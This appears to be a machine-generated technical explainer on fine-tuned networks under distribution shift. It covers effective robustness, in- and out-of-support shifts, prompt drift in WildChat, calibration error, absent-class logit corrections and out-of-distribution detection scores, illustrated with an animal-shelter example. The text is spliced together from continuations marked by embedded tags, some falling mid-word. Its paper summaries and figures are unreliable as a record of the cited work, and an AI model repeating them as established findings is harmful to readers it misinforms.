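In step 4, GRACE compares the three vectors by computing the volume of the solid they span. The volume is zero if all three are the same, but also if only two are the same and the third points elsewhere, so a low volume does not guarantee stable features.

GRACE resisted adversarial changes much better than full fine-tuning. Its average accuracy on adversarial tests was 22.4%, compared with 9.0%, and the largest curvature of its loss was less than half as high. Its average accuracy on unaltered shifted data was 57.0%, close to that of full fine-tuning (56.6%) and below both WiSE-FT (58.1%) and the unchanged CLIP (57.4%).

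That average includes eight datasets with classes other than ImageNet's, so it does not measure covariate shift alone. On the three shifted versions of ImageNet, GRACE scored 54.4%, compared with 56.0% for full fine-tuning and 56.1% for WiSE-FT. Adding GRACE's feature penalty to ordinary LoRA fine-tuning raised the wider average from 55.0% to 56.5%, while adding its curvature control lowered it to 54.0%.

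GRACE moved the weights a distance equal to 9% of the size of the pre-trained weights, compared with 8% for WiSE-FT and 38% for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was still more accurate than GRACE on the three ImageNet shifts.

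## How fine-tuned networks do when inputs shift again

Fine-tuned networks can do about equally well on new inputs even when their distances from M_S differ greatly, as with GRACE and full fine-tuning. Accuracy on the target data is often a better predictor of performance on new inputs than distance from M_S. When researchers train many networks from scratch on the same data, those with higher accuracy on that data usually do better on shifted inputs too, and plotting one accuracy against the other gives points close to a line. Pre-training has a benefit beyond raising accuracy on the target data only if it makes a network do better on shifted inputs than this line predicts.

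### Accuracy beyond the trend

Taori and colleagues named the height above the line effective robustness (ER). It is the network's accuracy on shifted inputs minus the accuracy that the line predicts from its accuracy on target inputs:

ER = A_U − Φ( a·Φ⁻¹(A_T) + b )

A_T and A_U are the accuracies on target and shifted inputs, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Applying Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies makes the trend straighter. The constants a and b come from a fit to the networks trained from scratch, so the result depends on which networks the researcher includes.

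Suppose a = 1 and b = −0.4. Halfway through fine-tuning, a network gets 70% of target inputs and 60% of shifted inputs right. The line predicts 55% for shifted inputs, so the network's ER is 5 points. By the end, the network gets 80% and 67% right. The line predicts 67%, so the network's ER is zero, even though it has become more accurate on both kinds of input.

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) found this pattern in real networks. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and measured ER after every pass through the target data. The shifted test sets included CIFAR-10.1, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet's classes. The networks' ER rose and then fell, often to zero, though a little remained on some shifts. Networks trained from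 random weights had no significant ER at any stage.

Larger and more diverse pre-training data gave more effective robustness (ER), as did data with harder examples. Near peak ER, the pre-trained networks correctly classified 10% of the images that every network in the comparison group got wrong. Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways of preserving ER, but none combined high ER with high accuracy on the target data. Some of the loss occurs even with frozen features, as Wortsman and colleagues also found. CLIP had ER on ImageNetV2 before any fine-tuning, but a linear probe on CLIP's features had none.

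### New inputs and biased target data

How much ER a network keeps after fine-tuning depends on the shift. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) compared 55 pre-trained networks, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 78 networks trained on ImageNet from scratch. Some of the pre-trained networks had substantial ER on ImageNet Sketch, which contains sketches of the same classes. On ImageNetV2, the highest ER of any network was 1.80 points. A lack of scale is unlikely to explain this low ER, because the largest network had a billion weights and was pre-trained on two billion captioned images.

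Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose as an explanation that pre-training helps with out-of-support shifts and does little for in-support ones. They call a shift in-support if every input from D_U could reasonably have come from D_T, and out-of-support if some could not. Importance weighting can correct only in-support shifts.

A classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs using two features shows why. Each feature is coded +1 if it suggests a cat and −1 if it suggests a dog. The animal's shape suggests the right answer in 80% of the target photographs. The setting does so in 90%, because the photographer usually photographs cats indoors and dogs outdoors. If the two features err independently and the animals are equally common, logistic regression on plenty of data converges to weights of log 4 ≈ 1.39 for shape and log 9 ≈ 2.20 for setting. Because the setting has the larger weight, it determines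 every prediction, and the classifier is right 90% of the time. If the photographer later swaps the settings, so that only 10% of cats are indoors and 10% of dogs outdoors, the classifier's accuracy falls to 10%.

Better starting weights would not have prevented this. As in the linear regression of Shachaf and colleagues, training preserves the starting weights only in directions that the target inputs do not span. If the classifier has a third feature, darkness, which is 0 in every target photograph, training that starts from weights of (5, −3, 0.4) ends at (1.39, 2.20, 0.4). Pre-training can therefore change the classifier's answers at night but not its reliance on the setting.

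Cohen-Wang and colleagues prove this only for linear classifiers. They also assume that no linear rule can separate the target data perfectly, because otherwise the logistic loss has no minimum. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, which are nonlinear and often fit their training data perfectly.

Swapping the settings is a covariate shift if the input is the whole photograph, because the photograph shows plainly which animal is in it and p(y|x) stays the same. But the classifier uses only two imperfect features, and for those the swap is a concept shift. The probability of a cat given an indoor setting and a dog-like shape fell from 0.69 to 0.03.

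### Testing the distinction on images

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested deep networks on four artificial shifts of ImageNet. They fine-tuned CLIP and a network pre-trained on labelled images, chose the learning rate by target accuracy, and measured ER against a network of the same design trained from scratch.

| Shift | Target images | Shifted images | Average ER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading tint (in-support) | Half have a tint specific to their class, half a random tint | All have a random tint | Close to zero |
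| Class frequencies (in-support) | 500 of the 1,000 classes supply 20% of the images | The same 500 classes supply 80% | Close to zero |
| New tint (out-of-support) | No added tint | All have a random tint | Substantial |
| Flip (out-of-support) | Upright | Upside down | Substantial |

The two tint experiments are the most useful to compare because their shifted images have the same kind of tint. Pre-training helped when the tint was new, but not when the network had learned from the target data to rely on it. Training a linear probe before full fine-tuning, the remedy for feature distortion, did not improve effective robustness on the in-support shifts.

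As an exception, the pre-trained networks had some ER when 90% of the target images had the tint of their class, perhaps because randomly tinted images were then rare enough to be almost new. CLIP also kept substantial ER under the misleading tint if fine-tuning used a low learning rate or few passes, but its accuracy was then generally lower on both target and shifted images. This fits the rise and fall of ER during fine-tuning, since a network that has barely started to learn the target data has not learned its biases either.

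Natural shifts usually mix familiar and new inputs, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues split the images in three shifted datasets into in-support and out-of-support groups. They trained a classifier to tell ImageNet images from shifted ones, much as in a classifier two-sample test, and used its calibrated output to estimate p_T(x)/p_U(x). Images with a ratio below 0.2 counted as out-of-support. On ImageNet Sketch and ImageNet-R, the 55 pre-trained networks had much higher ER on the out-of-support images than on the rest. Reweighting to make the two groups equally difficult narrowed the gap, but it remained large.

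The division is rough. Only 162 of the nearly 51,000 sketches counted as in-support, and with so few images, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Also, an image with a low ratio is much rarer in the target data but could still occur there. In the cats and dogs example, outdoor cats go from 5% to 45% of the photographs. Their ratio is 0.11, so the method would classify them as out-of-support even though the target data contain plenty of them.

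About four-fifths of ImageNetV2's images fell in the out-of-support group, yet pre-training gave very little ER on either group. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that the images in ImageNetV2 are more difficult rather than unfamiliar. New inputs may therefore be necessary for pre-training to help, but they are not sufficient.

Pre-training can even give a network the wrong prior. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Salman and colleagues pre-trained a network on ImageNet, which has a tennis ball class, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, which does not. The network remained highly sensitive to tennis balls in the picture, while one trained only on CIFAR-10 was not.

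### Changing the target data instead

If a bias comes from the target data, changing the data may reduce it more than changing M_S. In the cat-and-dog example, photographing half of each species indoors would bring the weight on the setting to zero. The classifier would then be right 80% of the time before and after any swap.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs in which 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. They divided the photographs into blond women, non-blond women, blond men and non-blond men, and judged a hair-colour classifier by its accuracy on the group where it did worst. CLIP fine-tuned on the whole collection scored hardly above the trend for networks trained from scratch on this measure. They then built a 64-image set from 32 photographs of women and 32 copies in which an image-editing model had changed only the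 hair colour. CLIP fine-tuned on this set had high overall accuracy and high ER, although the set contained no men. Networks trained from scratch on such edited images also had higher ER, but they needed far more images to approach CLIP's accuracy.

The figure of 64 doesn't reflect all the work involved. The researchers chose the training settings by averaging results over 32 such sets, sampled from a pool of 16,000 original and edited images, and someone also has to know which bias to remove.

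On satellite images, pre-training and correcting for underrepresented regions fixed mostly different errors. The networks were fine-tuned on images from 2002 to 2012, which included few examples from some regions of the world, and tested on images from 2016 and 2017. Starting from CLIP raised effective robustness (ER), and so did retraining the last layer with equal weight on each region. Doing both raised ER the most, and the combined network correctly classified most of the images that either change had fixed by itself.

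### When more pre-training data does worse

A good starting point helps only if fine-tuning preserves its advantages. In *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024), Hwang, Cheung and colleagues tested this with eight shifted versions of ImageNet, including sketches, cartoons and corrupted photographs. They fine-tuned a network on one of the eight, measured how its average accuracy on the other seven changed, and repeated this with each dataset as the target. In the main experiments, all the networks had already trained on ImageNet itself after their first pre-training, so ImageNet counts as source data here.

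Before fine-tuning, networks pre-trained on more data were more accurate. Average accuracy over the eight datasets was 61.5% for a network pre-trained on LAION-2B (about two billion captioned web images), 57.8% for one pre-trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K, and 42.7% for one pre-trained only on ordinary ImageNet. After full fine-tuning on the small target datasets, the LAION-2B networks lost more accuracy on the other datasets than networks with less pre-training data, and ended up less accurate. The network pre-trained only on ordinary ImageNet gained 1.3 points on average, to about 44%.

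The amount of pre-training data alone may not explain the collapse. The networks that collapsed had learned to match images with captions, while those pre-trained on labelled images did not collapse. But among the caption-trained networks, the damage grew with the amount of data, appearing with 400 million LAION images but not with 100 million. Linear probing worked best for the LAION-2B networks, so their features were still useful when fine-tuning did not change them.

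This does not contradict the results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who used all of ImageNet as target data and compared the outcome with training from scratch. Hwang and colleagues used much smaller target sets and compared each network with its own earlier state.

Whether fine-tuning helped or hurt accuracy on other datasets also depended on the target data. For the network pretrained only on ordinary ImageNet, full fine-tuning on corrupted photographs raised average accuracy on the other datasets by 5.9 points. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks had misclassified, lowered it by 4.0 points.

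Not all of these changes are effects of covariate shift. Some of the datasets are altered copies of the same ImageNet validation images, so a network fine-tuned on the cartoons may be tested on drawings of the same scenes, which would inflate its accuracy. Others, such as ImageNet-R, include only some of ImageNet's classes, and fine-tuning on them can make the network less accurate on the rest. Mai and colleagues, whom Hwang and colleagues cite, found that this drop in accuracy on absent classes came largely from badly scaled logits, and that adjusting the logits after training recovered much of it.

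### Shifts in what users ask

For language models that answer the public, D_U changes whenever people change what they ask. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. They took the first prompt and reply from about 479,000 English conversations and grouped them by date, by type of user (how early people joined and how often they wrote) and by location. Pairing the groups gave 192 combinations of D_T and D_U. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion weights on each of 27 target sets, producing 81 fine-tuned models.

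They measured the shift between 1,000 prompts from each side in four ways: MAUVE (where a lower score means a larger shift), the overlap in word sequences, how unlikely the new prompts were under the model, and how typical the new prompts were of the target set.

To measure the effect on performance, a second model was fine-tuned on other prompts from the deployment group or, for comparisons over time, on all prompts up to and including the deployment period. GPT-4o judged which model gave the better reply.

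| Difference between D_T and D_U | MAUVE | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random pairs of prompt sets had a MAUVE of 0.96, so all three kinds of shift are real. The shifted model lost 73% of contests on average. This loss rate does not measure a fall in accuracy, since a model can lose nearly every contest by a small margin. Excluding ties, the shifted model lost 54% of contests for time and 98% for type of user, compared with about half for each of two equally good models. The larger model was no better protected than the smaller ones.

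MAUVE scores do not predict these differences between rows. Prompts from different types of user were the most similar, yet models lost almost as often across user types as across locations, where the prompts were far less similar. The prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, but the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its contests on California's.

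Part of the discrepancy comes from the experimental design. In the tests over time, both models trained on the earlier prompts. For example, if the shifted model trained on periods 0 to 3 and the comparison model on periods 0 to 7, half of the comparison model's data also came from periods 0 to 3 and only an eighth came from period 7, the test period. In the tests across user types and locations, the comparison model trained entirely on prompts from the test group. Heavy users also tend to send the same template repeatedly with small changes, so the comparison model may have trained on near copies of the test prompts.

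The shift is also not purely covariate. Several OpenAI models wrote the replies in WildChat, so the same prompt could get a different kind of answer in another group. If GPT-4o preferred one OpenAI model's replies, a model fine-tuned on them would have an advantage that the distance between prompts doesn't measure.

MAUVE is more informative within the comparisons over time. As the gap between the training prompts and the test period grew, the measured shift increased and the shifted model tended to lose more often. Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a correlation but give no coefficient. Because both the shift and the losses tended to grow with the gap, they would correlate even if neither affected the other.

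### The size of a shift and its direction

In *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning*, Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the shift more gradually by changing the genre of the text. They fine-tuned all 12 layers of BERT on pairs of sentences from fiction to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They tested the model on pairs from government documents, telephone conversations, travel guides and the magazine *Slate*. The labels mean the same in every genre, so this is close to covariate shift.

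Within each genre, the researchers ordered the pairs by the cosine similarity between their features and the average fiction features, then measured the error in successive groups of 10,000. Error rose clearly with distance from fiction for government, telephone and *Slate*, but fluctuated within a narrow range for travel. On SNLI, a separate dataset that Deng and colleagues treat as a larger shift, error fell, rose and fell again as the distance increased. The trends look smoother than they would with separate groups because the groups within each genre overlapped and the plotted curves are moving averages. Similarity to an average also does not measure the direction in which a sentence differs from it.

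Deng and colleagues deliberately varied the direction in a second experiment, where BERT recognised paraphrases. They rotated 256 of its 768 features just before the last encoder layer. Error rose steadily with the angle when they rotated the features on which the classifier's two sets of weights differed most, but it rose and fell twice when they rotated those on which the weights differed least.

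A shift with a larger KL divergence can also reduce accuracy less than a smaller shift of another kind. When the photographer swaps the settings of the cats and dogs, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions of animal and setting is 1.76 nats. Half of the photographs still show cats and half are still indoors, but accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. A night camera produces images that never occur in the target data, so the divergence is infinite, but a network whose pre-trained features ignore the lighting may lose no accuracy.

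The shelter can reasonably use a distance to rank changes of the same kind, such as dusk and midnight photographs from the same camera, though it should expect some exceptions. To compare different kinds of change, such as a darker camera and a swap of kennels, it needs some labelled photographs of each.

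## Whether a fine-tuned network's confidence can be trusted

Until the shelter has labelled photographs from a new camera, it may have to judge the network's answers by their confidence, which is the largest softmax probability. This works only if the network is reasonably well calibrated, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.8, for example, are right about 80% of the time.

### Expected calibration error

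The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose M_T classifies 100 kennel photographs.

| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
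|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 or below | 40 | 0.60 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The network is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second. With a single bin, these errors would partly cancel. Average confidence is 0.81 and accuracy is 0.77, so the ECE would be 0.04. Two published ECEs are therefore hard to compare if they use different bins.

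Training can itself make a network overconfident. Once the network classifies every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by enlarging the logits. Tripling logits of 2, 1 and 0 leaves the predicted class the same but raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.95. Temperature scaling does the reverse by dividing all logits by a number T, chosen on held-out labelled data, and it never changes the predicted class. Dividing the original logits by T = 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51.

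### Errors that nobody checks

Suppose the shelter's staff check every photograph on which the network's confidence is 0.8 or below. If they make no mistakes, they correct the 14 errors in the second bin, but the 9 errors in the first enter the records uncorrected. A less accurate network with 30 errors, 28 of them at low confidence, would leave only 2 wrong entries, though it might give the staff more photographs to check.

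*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) describes a system in which hospital clinicians accept confident predictions and review the uncertain ones, a practice known as selective prediction. A confident error may therefore affect a patient before anyone looks at it.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that selective prediction will work. A network with 77% accuracy and a confidence of 0.77 on every photograph has an ECE of zero, but no confidence threshold separates its errors from its correct answers.

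Good calibration on target data can also disappear under pure covariate shift. Suppose that, among predictions made with confidence 0.9, M_T is right on all indoor photographs and 80% of outdoor ones. If the two kinds are equally common, its accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence. If the shelter then moves its camera outdoors, accuracy on these predictions falls to 80% while confidence stays at 0.9. A temperature chosen on the old photographs would not correct this, and OOD scores based on confidence would not reveal it.

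### Pre-training compared with training from scratch

In 2018, He and colleagues argued that networks trained from scratch for long enough can match the accuracy of pre-trained ones. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* that networks with equal accuracy can still differ in calibration. They pre-trained networks on ImageNet images shrunk to the size of the target images, fine-tuned all the weights on three smaller datasets, and compared these networks with ones of the same design trained from scratch.

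The results use two measures of calibration error. The mean absolute calibration error has the same form as the ECE, with bins of 100 predictions each. The root-mean-square (RMS) error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. All values are percentages.

| Calibration error | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS, trained from scratch | 6.4 | 13.3 | 8.5 |
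| RMS, pre-trained | 2.9 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| Mean absolute, trained from scratch | 2.9 | 10.3 | 7.0 |
| Mean absolute, pre-trained | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

Pre-training more than halved both errors on every dataset. Temperature scaling further reduced the pre-trained network's RMS error on Tiny ImageNet from 4.15% to 3.55%.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the starting weights. The networks trained from scratch made 100 passes through the target data, while the pre-trained ones made 10 or 20, at a low learning rate. Fewer passes leave less time for the logits to grow, so part of the gain could come from shorter training. In practice the shelter would get both benefits, since pre-training makes the short training sufficient.

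The source and target data were also fairly similar. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, and although Hendrycks and colleagues removed its 200 classes from the source data, the remaining pictures came from the same collection. Pre-training on Places365, a collection of scenes, gave an RMS error of 3.1% on CIFAR-10, almost as low as with ImageNet. But these are still ordinary photographs, so the result does not show what would happen with X-rays.

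In *The Impact of Domain Shift on the Calibration of Fine-Tuned Models*, Mohta and Raffel (2021) found that the calibration benefit diminishes when there is a domain shift between the pre-training and fine-tuning tasks. They present this as a qualification of the 2019 result. The smaller benefit may still be worth having, but the hospital should expect less help with calibration from ImageNet than the table suggests.

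Their finding concerns the gap between D_S and D_T, but the gap between D_T and D_U can have a different effect. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (2020) compared the fine-tuned language models BERT and RoBERTa with models without pre-training. On SNLI, where the test data resembled the training data, a simple model without pre-training had an ECE of 1.02%, lower than either pre-trained model's. On HellaSWAG, a commonsense test from outside the training domain, RoBERTa's ECE was 3.4 times lower than the simple model's. Testing on target data alone would not have shown this advantage of pre-training.

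More pre-training data does not seem to improve calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks pre-trained on different amounts of data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, and finds that the amount had little consistent effect on calibration error. Longer pre-training slightly increased calibration error, although it reduced the number of mistakes. The paper also identifies architecture as a major determinant of calibration. All the networks in the data-size experiment had some pre-training, so pre-training may still improve calibration compared with training from scratch.

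In 2025, *Where Are We with Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?* still found that image classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from random weights. It also found that improving calibration under shift often made it worse on familiar data. The shelter may therefore have to choose between trustworthy confidence on kennel photographs and on whatever images come later.

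### Classes missing from the target data

A simpler reason a network can be confidently wrong is that its fine-tuning data lack some of its classes. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) took classifiers that could already recognize all the classes in a dataset and fine-tuned them on images in a new style from about half of those classes. They then tested the classifiers on all the classes in that style. Accuracy on the absent classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on two shifted versions of ImageNet.

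The features did not cause the problem. To test them separately, the researchers replaced the last layer with a rule that assigns each image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own. They computed these averages from held-out images of every class, including the absent ones. With this rule, fine-tuning raised accuracy on the absent classes from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet versions, and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles.

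The fine-tuned network could still tell the absent classes apart when it had only those to choose from. But fine-tuning had changed the scale of its logits, which were now too high for the fine-tuning classes relative to the absent ones.

Suppose M_S recognises puppies, adult dogs, cats and rabbits, but the shelter fine-tunes it during a month when only dogs arrive. For a photograph of a cat, M_T might then give logits of 5 for puppy, 3 for adult dog, 4 for cat and 1 for rabbit. It correctly ranks cat above rabbit but answers "puppy". Mai and colleagues add the same number γ to the logits of all the classes absent from fine-tuning, here cat and rabbit. With γ = 2, the logit for cat rises to 6 and M_T correctly answers "cat". A clear photograph of a puppy, with a logit of 8 for puppy and 2 for cat, still gets the right answer.

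They call this correction "calibration", but unlike temperature scaling, it changes which class the network predicts, and they judge it by accuracy, not ECE. They propose two ways to choose γ without images of the absent classes. One uses the average gap between the logits of absent classes and those of incorrect fine-tuning classes. The other treats some of the fine-tuning classes as absent and finds the γ that balances accuracy between those classes and the rest.

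| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet versions, fine-tuning classes | ImageNet versions, absent classes | Office-Home, fine-tuning classes | Office-Home, absent classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained network | 23.5 | 23.8 | 61.8 | 65.5 |
| Fine-tuned network | 81.3 | 3.5 | 88.3 | 22.4 |
| With γ from the average gap | 80.3 | 30.5 | 87.7 | 44.9 |
| With γ from pretend-absent classes | 60.1 | 54.0 | 82.3 | 63.1 |
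| With γ tuned on the test data | 73.6 | 47.6 | 79.1 | 66.9 |

The last row is an upper reference point because it uses the test labels, which aren't available in practice. The two practical methods can differ a lot. On a third benchmark of eight varied datasets, using pretend-absent classes lowered overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%, while using the average gap raised it to 66.8%.

These results complicate the claim that fine-tuning destroys what a network has learned. Adding one number to half of the logits could not restore lost knowledge, so the fall from 23.8% to 3.5% does not mean that the knowledge was gone. Knowledge of the absent classes likely survives because fine-tuning contains no examples of them. It lowers all their logits in nearly the same way, so their order changes little.

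The low logits were in a sense correct, because the network had learned that rabbits never occurred in the shelter's fine-tuning data. They become wrong when rabbits return, which is a label shift. If p(x|y) stays the same, adding log(p_U(y)/p_T(y)) to the logit of each class y corrects the shift exactly. This correction is infinite for a class with p_T(y) = 0, so γ has to be set another way.

Fine-tuning can still do damage that no value of γ can repair. Mai and colleagues summarized the trade-off between the two groups of classes across all values of γ as an area, which is larger when a network does well on both. On Office-Home, the area was about 0.50 before fine-tuning. It rose to 0.63 after fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent, but fell to 0.24 or less with Adam, another common training algorithm, at its default learning rate. With a learning rate a hundred times lower, Adam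 did as well as stochastic gradient descent. Fine-tuning on only five of the 65 classes also reduced accuracy on the other 60, even when the network chose only among those 60.

The results also do not rule out feature distortion on unfamiliar inputs such as infrared photographs, because the absent classes appeared in the same style as the fine-tuning images.

### Priors that favour uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

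The corrections described so far adjust the logits after training. Another approach is to change fine-tuning itself by using a prior, a probability distribution that favours some network weights over others before any training on the target data. L2-SP, for example, amounts to a prior centred on the pre-trained weights. But we can infer little from a prior over weights about how confident the network will be on an infrared image.

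*Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* (Rudner, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds a prior that favours weights for which the network is uncertain on a particular set of inputs. An earlier version of the paper specifies that these inputs are meaningfully different from the fine-tuning data, so the reference distribution is D_T rather than D_S.

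The hospital system of Lechuga López and colleagues uses the same kind of prior. Training finds a distribution q over the weights θ that maximises

E_q[log p(y|x, θ)] − KL(q‖p) − E_q[c(x_c, θ)].

The first term rewards a good fit to the labelled training data, and the second keeps q close to an ordinary prior p. The third penalises confident outputs on the context inputs x_c, which stand in for the unfamiliar data and need no labels. *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks* (Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method that similarly penalises logits far from zero on context inputs. If every logit is zero, all classes have equal probability.

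The choice of context inputs determines where the network learns to be uncertain. Lechuga López and colleagues use corrupted copies of training examples, such as blurred or inverted chest X-rays and patient records with noise added or the time order reversed. They also use data from real patients whose X-rays and records have unusually dissimilar features. For predicting deaths in hospital, the method was substantially better at selective prediction than the alternatives they tested, with competitive accuracy.

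Corrupted copies of training images can be a poor choice of context inputs if the network should handle such images well, because the uncertainty-aware prior discourages confident answers on them, even correct ones. The function-space method of Yuan and colleagues also uses altered training images, but it penalises M_T for departing from the outputs of M_S on them. That penalty would preserve a confident correct answer for a slightly recoloured photograph of a cat. Sunny phone snapshots lie far from D_T but near D_S, so using them as context inputs could also send many correct answers to the staff for checking.

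Rudner, Pan and colleagues report significant improvements in calibration, selective prediction and the detection of semantic shift, on both image and text classification. The improvement in detecting semantic shift applies more directly to the fox than to the infrared cat. Low confidence is always appropriate for the fox because no available answer is right, but it is appropriate for the cat only if the network is likely to be wrong.

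*Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* addresses covariate shift, though not fine-tuning in particular. It proposes a method whose prior depends on the new inputs as well as the training data. This prior raises uncertainty on inputs far from the training distribution. The method simulates shifts by drawing small random samples from the training data. These samples can change how common each kind of input is, but they cannot include kinds missing from the training data.

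*Where Are We with Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?* found that methods designed for calibration under shift did not necessarily improve much on simpler corrections applied after training. The most robust of these corrections used a small amount of data unrelated to the task. For the shelter, this might be pictures of furniture and cars.

### Fine-tuned language models

Work on language models more often compares M_T with M_S than with a network trained from scratch. *Bayesian low-rank adaptation for large language models* (2023) describes large pre-trained models as reasonably well calibrated, and notes that even large-scale fine-tuning to follow instructions leaves them poorly calibrated. This doesn't conflict with the 2019 image results, because fine-tuning could raise a model's ECE from 2% to 5% while a model trained from scratch on the same data had an ECE of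 10%.

The paper's remedy is to average the predictions from many plausible settings of the LoRA adapters instead of using just one. If one setting gives an answer a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.51, the average is 0.75. Settings that fit the target data about equally well should agree on familiar inputs but may disagree on others, so averaging should lower confidence mostly where it is least justified. The method greatly improved the calibration of a fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on six commonsense reasoning tasks, and it also helped on inputs outside the fine-tuning distribution.

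Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025) report in *C-LoRA* that LoRA fine-tuning often produces overconfident predictions when there are few training examples. They argue that earlier methods for estimating uncertainty neglect the characteristics of each input, so they make the adapters depend on the input.

Vision foundation models, however, can be underconfident after fine-tuning on a few examples per class. Temperature scaling can correct either problem, with T above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one, but the shelter would need labelled photographs to know which kind of network it has.

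## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with one network

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every photograph, but the shelter may also want to set aside photographs that the network should not classify. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection does this by rejecting any input whose OOD score falls below a threshold. The scores described here come from a single network, normally M_T with D_T as the familiar distribution, although the shelter could compute the same scores from M_S. Most of the experiments below used networks trained on only one dataset, which takes the place of D_T.

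### The threshold, FPR95 and AUROC

Here a high score means a familiar input, though some published scores use the opposite convention. The shelter can set its threshold without any OOD examples by scoring held-out kennel photographs and picking the value that 95% of them exceed. The false positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95) is the share of OOD inputs that also exceed this value. "Positive" means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts, and a lower FPR95 is better.

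AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures detection performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. AUROC equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

A detector with a high AUROC can still accept many OOD inputs. Suppose the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 2 for kennel photographs and 0 for foxes. The AUROC is 92%, but the FPR95 is 36%. Neither measure depends on how rare foxes are. If 100 of 10,000 incoming photographs show foxes, the detector rejects 64 of them along with 495 photographs of dogs and cats, so only about one rejected photograph in nine shows a fox.

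### Scores from the logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, max_k p_k, which is the network's confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting both mistakes and OOD inputs. They also warned that the probability is misleading when read as a confidence on its own. But detection only requires OOD inputs to score lower than in-distribution inputs, so a network that gives foxes a confidence of 0.90 can still detect them if it gives nearly all dogs and cats 0.99.

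The energy score uses the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards:

−E(x) = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 2, 1 and 0 as for logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the negative energies are 2.41 and 12.41. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network's softmax confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number, but the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

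The two scores are closely related, since the log of the top probability equals the largest logit minus the negative energy. The largest logit and the negative energy both tend to be high for familiar inputs, so subtracting them removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs that a detector could use.

Replacing the softmax score with the energy score lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 across six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only slightly, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets. The energy score therefore helped mostly near the threshold that FPR95 uses.

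Liu and colleagues also argue that the energy is theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. However, adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy without changing the training loss, so the loss alone does not force familiar images to have high negative energy. Any alignment must also come from the network's architecture and the way it trains.

### Scores from the features

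Another approach is to compare an input's features h(x) with those of the training images. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures differences relative to how much the features normally vary:

1. Compute the features of every training image.
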